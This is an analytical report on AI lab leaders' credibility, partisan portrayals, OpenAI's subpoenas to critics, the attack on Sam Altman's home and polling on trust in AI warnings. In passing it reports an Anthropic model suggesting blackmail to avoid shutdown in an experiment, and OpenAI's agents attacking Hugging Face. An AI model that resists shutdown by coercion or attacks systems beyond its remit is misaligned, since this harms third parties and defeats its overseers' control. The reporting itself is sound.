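Even a complete set of private records would only show what leaders told their colleagues and themselves. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks Amodei's call for a slowdown is a case of "civilized self-deception" (Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*). He can't see into Amodei's mind any better than other outsiders can. But the possibility is serious, because people who have talked themselves into a convenient belief will repeat it in emails, diaries and sworn testimony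 without lying.

Brockman's private writing shows how even a sincere record may leave someone's motives unclear. In 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI's founders were not willing to destroy the world in a race. A year earlier he had written in his journal, which Musk's lawyers later obtained, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He was probably sincere both times. He could want both to be a billionaire and to save the world, and he might not have known which he would choose if he had to.

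Coxon described something similar at work, telling Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. The fear may be real, but it also supports what the company would want to do anyway. So does Amodei's belief that safe practices spread faster when a careful company is in the lead. He acknowledges the tension, since being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

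Mallaby is more forgiving. He noticed that people giving lectures on how AI could wipe out humanity sometimes smiled or laughed, which he put down to the absurdity of the subject. He thinks lab leaders react to technology as everyone else does, but more strongly. They are excited and frightened by it, and inclined to go ahead. If he is right, many leaders have no hidden motive that a leaked document could expose.

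Costly acts don't solve this problem either, because self-deceived people also make sacrifices for what they believe. Amodei's decision to delay a training run may show that he believes Anthropic should be careful, but it doesn't show whether he would still believe Anthropic should exist if it were losing money. Leaders would reveal more by publishing in advance the evidence that would make them stop, such as a particular failure in a safety test, and letting outside evaluators run the test. If the failure occurred, a leader who had rationalized the decision to keep building would have to ignore a result that everyone else could see.

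## How the two sides portray each other

Nobody can directly observe a leader's motives, so journalists and advocates often portray leaders as stock characters, usually the reluctant builder, the hypocrite, the salesman of fear or the man nobody should trust. The same leader can appear as all four. Lab leaders and their allies portray the advocates as stock characters too.

### How journalists and critics describe lab leaders

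One portrait of the lab leader is the reluctant builder, who fears AI but builds it so that someone less careful doesn't get there first. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March 2026, attributes this argument to Amodei. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, took the side of Amodei's company, Anthropic, in October 2025, a week after Sacks had accused it of regulatory capture, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. The evidence for this portrait comes mostly from what leaders say about themselves, though Anthropic's more expensive decisions also give it some support. The portrait also depends on what rivals would have built by now if Anthropic had never existed, which nobody can check.

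Critics portrayed Altman as a hypocrite when he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI in April 2026, after a firebomb hit the gate of his home. In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the journalist Casey Newton replied that Altman and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms, and that the blog post calling for calm contained some of this language. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* makes a similar case from leaders' public remarks, including Altman's comment in 2023 that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us". These statements are public and show that Altman's tone was inconsistent, but a man who sincerely feared AI might also want calm after such an attack.

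Some critics say that AI lab leaders exaggerate the danger of AI to raise money. On a call that Axios quoted in March 2026, the former technology executive Steve Dowling described the warnings as "part fundraising", with some self-justification and perhaps a little ego. Axios noted that Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before, which shows that the warnings didn't scare investors away, but not that they attracted any. Axios also quoted a consultant who said that some executives considered the warnings honest, and reported that several AI chief executives were privately nervous about a movement to ban AI by 2028. Executives who were using fear purely to sell would probably have noticed by then that it was frightening customers, and changed their approach.

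The individual portrayed as untrustworthy is almost always Altman. On April 6, 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of him by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It ran to 16,000 words, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Farrow said the two had interviewed more than 100 people, obtained over 200 pages of documents and read previously unpublished internal memos, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They also spoke to Altman, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

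This portrait has by far the best evidence of the four, although some of the witnesses have interests of their own. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever and Amodei, who were among those who wrote the memos, both went on to found competing companies. But they compiled the material while they still worked at OpenAI, which weakens the objection that they were commercial rivals. That objection applies better to people who talked to reporters later. The journalist Robert Wright, in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026), guessed that people with a stake in OpenAI became more willing to criticize Altman once the company was losing ground to Anthropic. He called this speculation. If he is right, the criticisms may still be true, but other leaders' colleagues may be keeping similar complaints to themselves while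 their companies are doing well.

Drawing on the article, Gary Marcus asked in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* whether anyone would want Altman deciding alone to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon. That concern is a good reason for outside review, and it would be nearly as good a reason if Altman were scrupulously honest, since honest people also make bad decisions under pressure.

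The computer scientist Cal Newport added a fifth character, the zealot, the day after Coxon resigned in September 2026. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, he argued that the current danger comes from one narrow type of AI agent, which developers equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running for days. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue, so he suspected that they continued because of a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

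Newport presents the motive as a guess. His other evidence is public posts by Anthropic employees, and he overstates what they say. Hubinger and Marks warned that AI could kill everyone but did not threaten to do it, and neither said in the posts Newport quotes that he had no interest in stopping. Newport's explanation also conflicts with Dowling's. Greed is a poor explanation for building these agents if they earn the companies almost nothing, and a theory about prophets is unnecessary if frightening the public helps with fundraising. Critics who use both explanations at once can account for anything a lab does.

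### The advice to give lab heads no sway

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than most journalists by advising policymakers who are convinced of the danger not to give lab heads any influence. The advice appears in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Their argument is mostly about how to stop the AI race, not about character. They want a globally coordinated halt, which the heads of AI companies would probably oppose. They write that Altman couldn't deliver a halt even if he wanted to, because OpenAI and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and other companies would carry on without OpenAI. They conclude that a workable plan can't depend on his agreement, and that policymakers should instead consult people who know how to make chips, build data centers and check whether foreign countries are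 complying.

The authors say that, judging from public reports and private interactions, lab executives don't seem like "rule-abiding or honest people" with whom governments could make deals. They say they would like to be wrong about this. By the end of the page they are much less cautious, and describe lab heads as people distinguished mainly by lying to the public and endangering others. In a footnote, they call the labs' own writings "heavy on spin and short on substance", but tell newcomers to judge for themselves.

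A reader can agree that lab leaders shouldn't have a veto over safety rules without accepting the accusation that they are dishonest. Governments don't let airlines veto safety rules, however honest their executives are. An official can deny lab leaders a veto without ignoring them, by demanding facts about unreleased models while refusing to negotiate over the rules.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a policymaker does need a lab leader's input, "the least bad option is probably Demis Hassabis". By 2025, at least one of them had dealt with every leading lab head, and Hassabis was the only one they had seen consistently keep his word. He had also seemed to make fewer destructive decisions. They say they have low confidence in this recommendation and that it is purely relative to the other lab leaders. They also mention people who said they had founded rival labs because they feared Hassabis,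 and who "may know something we don't".

These caveats are fair, but they don't let readers check the ranking. The authors don't describe the dealings, say what Hassabis promised or give the number of promises each leader made. The number matters. If every leader broke one promise in ten, one who had made the authors three promises would have a 73% chance of a perfect record (0.9³), while one who had made twenty would have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). The second leader would probably look less reliable just because he had made them more promises.

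The promises may also have been easy to keep. Keeping an agreement with a small nonprofit, perhaps to attend a meeting or keep a conversation private, is little evidence that someone would honor a safety commitment that cost Google billions of dollars.

The ranking shows what its authors think, and they have no obvious reason to make it up. They want Google DeepMind to stop along with everyone else, so they gain nothing by flattering its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. An official could reasonably use the ranking to decide which lab leader to call first, but would need much more to decide whether to believe Hassabis about an unreleased model, and the authors don't claim to provide it. They could make the ranking more useful by publishing a list of promises and what came of them, where confidentiality allows.

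Kumar reports that in July 2025 Hinton praised Hassabis as one of the few leaders trying to address the risks of AI, though he called the people who control AI "oligarchs" and thought most big technology companies weren't taking the risks seriously. Hinton used to work at Google, so he was in a better position than most to know, but he may also feel some loyalty to former colleagues.

Hinton praised Hassabis for understanding the danger and wanting to do something about it, while Yudkowsky and Soares praised his reliability. A leader could have either quality without the other, so the two opinions don't corroborate each other, though together they make Hassabis look better than either does alone. Both opinions are also comparisons with other lab leaders, whom all three men rate poorly. The secret negotiations over Project Mario are better evidence that Hassabis cared about oversight, because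 they left documents.

### Doomers, front groups and dark money

People in the AI industry often call those who warn of extinction "doomers". Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard in April 2026 that doomers have a "very negative and dark view of humanity" (Angelo 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). This misdescribes their argument, which is about machines and doesn't depend on people being bad. Lehane also complained that people kept predicting extreme events that hadn't happened. The frightening predictions Angelo gives as examples are about jobs, and they came from Amodei and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman.

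Opponents also accuse safety advocates of working for somebody else. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report from 2026, describes how political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump accuse doomers of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

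The claim about Anthropic has some basis. Two of the safety movement's most influential donors, Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in the company and could profit from strict rules on its competitors. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone, so someone secretly trying to enrich its shareholders would have proposed milder rules.

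The investments might still affect which proposals advocates make. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Post there was a real risk of many advocates being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. If so, the donors' interests make the movement softer on the labs, nearly the opposite of what Andreessen and Sacks complain about.

Some advocates understand why outsiders are suspicious. Transformer quotes a survey of 17 AI safety experts in which Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives when these lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power. Another researcher, Daniel Filan, compared the leading labs to three oil companies whose founders had been very worried about climate change.

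### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena for documents. Calvin was the top lawyer at Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had supported SB 53 and criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Tyler Johnston, founder and sole employee of the Midas Project, another OpenAI critic, received a subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. At least seven nonprofits received them, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

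OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with people who had a "commercial competitive interest" against OpenAI. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) also reports Calvin's account, in which Musk did not fund Encode and OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while legislators were still debating SB 53.

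Kwon published the demands in full to show what they were about, and Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*. Some of the demands fit Kwon's explanation much better than others.

| What OpenAI asked Encode for | How well Kwon's explanation covers it |
|---|---|
| Documents about any part Musk played in founding or funding Encode | Fully |
| Communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute | Mostly, since Musk and Meta compete with OpenAI, but the institute doesn't |
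| The names of all donors, with dates and amounts | Partly, since a list would reveal a hidden competitor but also every unrelated donor |
| All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure | Weakly, since restructuring was an issue in the lawsuit but also the subject of Encode's own campaign |
| All documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | Hardly at all |

OpenAI's interest in the Future of Life Institute was less strange than Mowshowitz suggests, because Musk had pledged the institute $10 million a decade earlier. The demand about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. Kwon answered that asking for "all" documents is standard, and that lawyers on each side then negotiate what to hand over. Calvin says his lawyers objected and OpenAI never replied. That would fit a routine request that was too broad, since OpenAI didn't fight for the documents, but also an attempt to frighten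 people, which could have worked on the evening the deputy arrived.

Johnston's case is harder for OpenAI to explain, because the Midas Project wasn't involved in the lawsuit. He wrote that if the company had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, it demanded all documents about its governance, which he said amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had discussed the restructuring with. Kwon replied that the Midas Project was newly formed and had campaigned on Musk's side of the issue, and that this raised questions about coordination.

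At the end of August, a magistrate judge blocked further OpenAI requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and said questions about Meta's role would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The subpoenas also worried people inside OpenAI, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment. At possible risk to his career, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

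None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but a three-person organization can feel intimidated by a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars even if the company doesn't intend it. OpenAI's lawyers could have asked about Musk's money without asking for private messages about a bill. Kwon's question about funding was still reasonable, because a group that lobbies for laws should be willing to say who pays for it, and American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names.

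### Who pays for the message

Advocates also pay people to spread their warnings. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects by the time of the Post's report and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors videos by established creators because its own YouTube videos had received a total of just over 8,000 views in about two years. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for creators, required 60% of their output during the program to deal with AI's effects on society. Topics could include automation at work as well as extinction, and the program did not dictate the creators' conclusions.

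People who take a sponsor's money don't always agree with the sponsor. Hank Green's science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, but Green told the Post that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Someone who saw only the episode might assume that he shared ControlAI's fears. Payment matters most when viewers don't know about it, or don't know what the speaker would have said without it.

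An audience can encourage exaggeration even when no donor is involved. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, posted one about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. Critics who call lab leaders salesmen of fear should be willing to call this salesmanship too, even though the detail was real.

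The industry spends heavily as well. Wright puts Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future at $50 million, and Transformer reports that the fund had disclosed more than $75 million in contributions and claimed to have raised $140 million. By comparison, the institute's media budget is $1.2 million a year. But wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over the previous decade, mostly on research and on persuading experts and officials, so advocates are better funded than this comparison suggests.

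Disclosure lets people allow for a bias, though it doesn't remove it. On the podcast All-In, co-hosted by Sacks, the investor Brad Gerstner praised Anthropic for withholding its Mythos model and argued that AI needed no more regulation. Another co-host disclosed to listeners that Gerstner's firm had billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI. Newton states in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and the Post discloses its content partnership with OpenAI. Advocates and the creators they sponsor should disclose such ties too, including when a donor owns part of a lab.

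### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Associated Press) that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" that threatened Altman.

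Prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home with attempted murder and other crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer said he had been having a mental health crisis and called the charges excessive, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

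Industry allies blamed the advocates for the attack within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that doomers should look at "what they have helped incite", and called the attack the logical outcome of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Others on X replied that AI executives had made similar predictions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), another Post report. Altman at first seemed to blame the New Yorker investigation, writing that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. The Verge reported that he later retreated from his remarks about the article.

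The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI condemned the attack. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages in its online forum over two years. None explicitly called for violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous".

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Neither a book predicting extinction nor an investigation of a chief executive's honesty comes close to meeting that test. Yudkowsky's proposal that countries should be prepared to bomb illegal data centers concerns enforcement by governments and doesn't invite readers to attack data centers themselves.

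John Sherman, a video producer who campaigns on AI risk, came closer than any of them to advocating violence. Speaking hypothetically on a podcast, he had said that the right response to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". He named both a target and a crime. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips of the remark circulated. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. The center held him to a stricter standard than the law would have, well before anyone attacked Altman's home.

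Speech can be legal and still make violence more likely. Wright argues that speakers aren't morally responsible for crimes they didn't encourage, but that it's reasonable to ask which kinds of speech raise the risk. If, hypothetically, one listener in ten million turned violent, a message that reached 50 million people would produce about five attackers, even if nearly every advocate were peaceful. The same reasoning applies to executives, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement about extinction that reached a very large audience.

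Transformer cites the climate movement as a reason for optimism, since decades of dire warnings haven't led to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate change is usually described as gradual harm with many culprits, whereas some AI warnings are about a few companies whose next product might kill everyone.

Wright suspects that seeing rich people block regulation may have contributed as much to the attack as Yudkowsky's arguments did. That is possible, but the evidence released so far points more to the arguments, since the document found on the suspect discussed extinction. The document doesn't show that he would have been peaceful if he had never read about extinction. People can also hate data centers without believing in superintelligence. Days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman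 and left a note that said "No data centers".

RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) argues that apocalyptic language has itself become dangerous. It mentions an earlier incident in which OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that a man had threatened to buy weapons and kill its employees. The article asks researchers and activists to consider "dialing down the doomer rhetoric". But someone who believes the danger is real can't honestly understate it to keep a stranger calm, and critics already accuse lab leaders of softening what they believe.

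Agustín Covarrubias, whose nonprofit Kairos encourages people to work on AI risk, didn't think the safety community was to blame. But he wanted it to work actively on preventing radicalization, because people can mistake such high stakes for a justification of extreme acts. Advocates can explain why violence would fail without changing their estimate of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares already explain that if Altman disappeared from OpenAI tomorrow, the company would replace him and the race would continue.

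## How access and suspicion affect public understanding

Most people will never get to question a lab leader, so they have to decide whom to believe about the dangers of AI. Pollsters have a fairly good idea whom the public trusts, but researchers know much less about whether a leader's apparent motives change what people believe, or whether answering critics would help.

### Whom people trust on AI safety

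In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult showed 1,048 American adults a list of statements about AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% that the companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products might do (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). A third agreed that the companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk. Many of that third may have been thinking of jobs or privacy, because only 20% of all respondents saw a real risk that AI products would end human civilization.

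While 12% of respondents expressed trust in the leaders, 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies and at least 60% endorsed neither statement, so most of those who didn't express trust didn't express distrust either. In Morning Consult's separate tracking of brands, 73% of adults had no opinion of Anthropic. Respondents also trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, which is awkward for advocates who want the government to supervise the companies. The share who trusted the companies was 14 points below the share who didn't, and for the government the gap was 28 points.

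The Future of Life Institute paid for a larger survey in the autumn of 2025, around the time it published its call for a ban on superintelligence. The research firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% would most trust AI researchers or international bodies for guidance on AI safety, far fewer chose the companies or their leaders, and one in five trusted nobody.

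The sponsor campaigns on this issue, and some of the survey's design choices suited its campaign. The 69% figure combines university researchers with researchers at nonprofits, and the institute is a nonprofit. Before answering questions about superhuman AI, respondents read that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. But pollsters who don't campaign on the issue have found similar attitudes. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

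The institute's survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This gap does not clearly show that people who understand AI fear it more, because the test partly measured who had been listening to safety advocates. It gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, two of the advocates' favorite examples. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less worried than most, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

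Lab leaders who warn of catastrophe don't seem to have gained a reputation for honesty among young people. In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that at least 65% distrusted every one of them. In Gizmodo's rounded figures, about 75% distrusted Amodei, who warns of disaster, and about 70% distrusted Zuckerberg and Huang, who dismiss such warnings. These gaps are too small to mean much, and the two outlets disagree about Altman, whom TechSpot ranked second most trusted of the nine.

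Scientists have an advantage over executives, but it is smaller in AI than in other fields. In a 2025 study announced by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues found that Americans see AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general.

Axios' *Direct communication from CEOs builds more trust, per new survey* (2025) describes a poll of 1,084 likely voters about which sources they trust when a company is in a crisis. The chief executive was the most trusted (22%), followed by senior management (20%) and frontline employees (18%). Only 8% wanted to hear from a spokesperson. The poll wasn't about AI, but it suggests that OpenAI lost little credibility with the public by sending its chief strategy officer to the Australian hearing instead of Altman. However, the sources people say they trust may differ from those that would persuade them, and none of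 these pollsters asked whether people would think better of a chief executive who faced hostile critics.

### An hour with Nate Soares at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a public book event at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

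Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares was helping to measure his own persuasiveness. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if outsiders did little to stop the AI companies.

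| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. Over the whole group, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but a few people changing their answers could move it that far, because respondents could choose from only seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

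The audience was atypical, with a median estimate already around 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no control group. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced.

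The event affected newcomers most, but that doesn't show that they understood the subject better afterward. Their confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than the group average. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign of greater clarity. But an hour with one speaker is little basis for confidence, and someone who had absorbed the objections might have become less sure. Estimates were similar across experience levels at the start, but by the end newcomers were more worried than people who knew the subject well. Perhaps the newcomers hadn't yet heard the best replies, or perhaps the experienced people were too set in their views to change them. Asking everyone to state the strongest objection to Soares's argument would have been a better test of understanding.

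No lab leader took part, so the study can't show what one would have added. A university could test this by randomly assigning people to hear Soares either with a moderator or with an executive who disagrees with him.

### Short messages and a real attack

Far more people will see a sentence about extinction than will spend an hour on the subject. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people more likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst.

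Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. It only ranked messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message may have persuaded some people. Each theme's result also depended on just three sentences, and the mental health theme did badly largely because of one, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

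The Harvard results don't contradict this, because Soares had an hour to change the beliefs of people who had chosen to come, while ordinary people in the message test said which sentence would get them to act. Many people seem to accept the argument without wanting to campaign on it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 66% considered potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

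In focus groups run by the research firm Engagious in the summer of 2026, lab leaders' warnings did less to convince people of AI's dangers than an account of a real attack did. Liberal and conservative men and women used dials to record their reactions to scripts. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script said that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

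Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no numbers, including how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For the August version, for example, it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanizing. The Hugging Face story may therefore not explain the whole effect. The July groups also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which suggests that advocates may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to win support for regulation.

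### When a speaker seems to argue against self-interest

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment in which students received a speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some learned that the speaker was a politician with a business background, or that he was addressing the company's supporters. Others learned that he was an environmentalist addressing environmentalists. The speech persuaded students more when they would not have expected it from that speaker or in front of that audience, since they then assumed he said it because it was true.

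Researchers have distinguished two biases that listeners may suspect in a speaker. His background may have distorted his view of the facts, which is called knowledge bias, or he may be telling an audience what it wants to hear, which is called reporting bias. Lab leaders face both suspicions, since they may have talked themselves into a convenient belief or may be choosing their words to please investors.

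It's unclear which way this effect works for chief executives. A chief executive who calls the company's own product potentially lethal seems to be speaking against self-interest, like the businessman who attacks the polluter, and so should be unusually persuasive. But a listener who thinks frightening claims attract investment will see the same warning as an advertisement and discount it.

*Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments on a simpler case. People estimated the value of used cars with help from advisers who differed in mechanical expertise and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. People gave more weight to advice from advisers with more expertise. Correcting for bias is fairly easy here because everyone knows that the seller's friend is likely to overstate the car's value.

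The public doesn't know whether lab leaders overstate or understate the risks of AI. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Suppose one listener thinks leaders add 15 points to impress investors, while another thinks they subtract 15 to avoid alarming people. The first will conclude that Amodei believes 10%, and the second 40%. This hypothetical example shows how suspicion can push people apart instead of making everyone more skeptical. Someone who has read mostly about leaders using fear to sell AI will adjust the estimate downward, while someone who has read mostly about Coxon's resignation will adjust it upward.

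This may partly explain why liberals and conservatives reacted differently to the July script, though conservatives could also object to Altman or Amodei in particular. The theory fits the August result better, because OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked another company was plainly against its interest. A vivid true story might have worked just as well whoever told it, though.

### The experiment that is missing

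Nobody seems to have published an experiment that attributes the same warning about AI catastrophe to a chief executive for some readers and to an independent scientist for others. The nearest equivalent is an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur on messages about AI's energy use, in which it made very little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. But neither has much to gain from what people think about energy use, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of a messenger's self-interest.

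*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also comes close to testing whether a writer's name affects how readers react to an argument. AI experts read a randomly chosen passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, one from a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Both the text and the name changed from passage to passage, so any difference in the experts' reactions could have come from either.

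The missing experiment would be cheap. Researchers could write one warning and one reassurance, attribute each to a lab's chief executive or to a university scientist, and ask readers separately how likely a catastrophe is and whether the speaker is sincere. If readers think fear sells AI, the chief executive's warning should persuade them less than the scientist's identical one. If they think fear hurts sales, it should persuade them more. Suppose estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 30 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, the researchers would need about

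16 × (30 ÷ 5)² = 576 people in each group,

or about 2,300 in the four groups. That is only slightly more than the Future of Life Institute paid to survey in 2025.

### Why Coxon's post spread

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic resembles a natural version of this experiment. Executives had warned about extinction for years, but when Coxon gave up shares to leave and said much the same thing, his post passed 100 million views within days. People may have listened because he had nothing to sell, but the view count alone doesn't establish that.

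Other employees' resignation posts count against that explanation. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post had roughly 1 million views in its first 48 hours. If resigning were enough to make a warning spread, Sharma's should have done far better, since he left the same company only seven months before Coxon.

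Lichtenberg considers several other differences. Senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon, and politicians reacted within about two days, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". Americans had also turned against data centers in the meantime. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of about 1,300 adults, most of whom answered in both late winter and early summer. Opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. So weeks before Coxon's post, the public had grown angrier at the industry without becoming more pessimistic about the technology.

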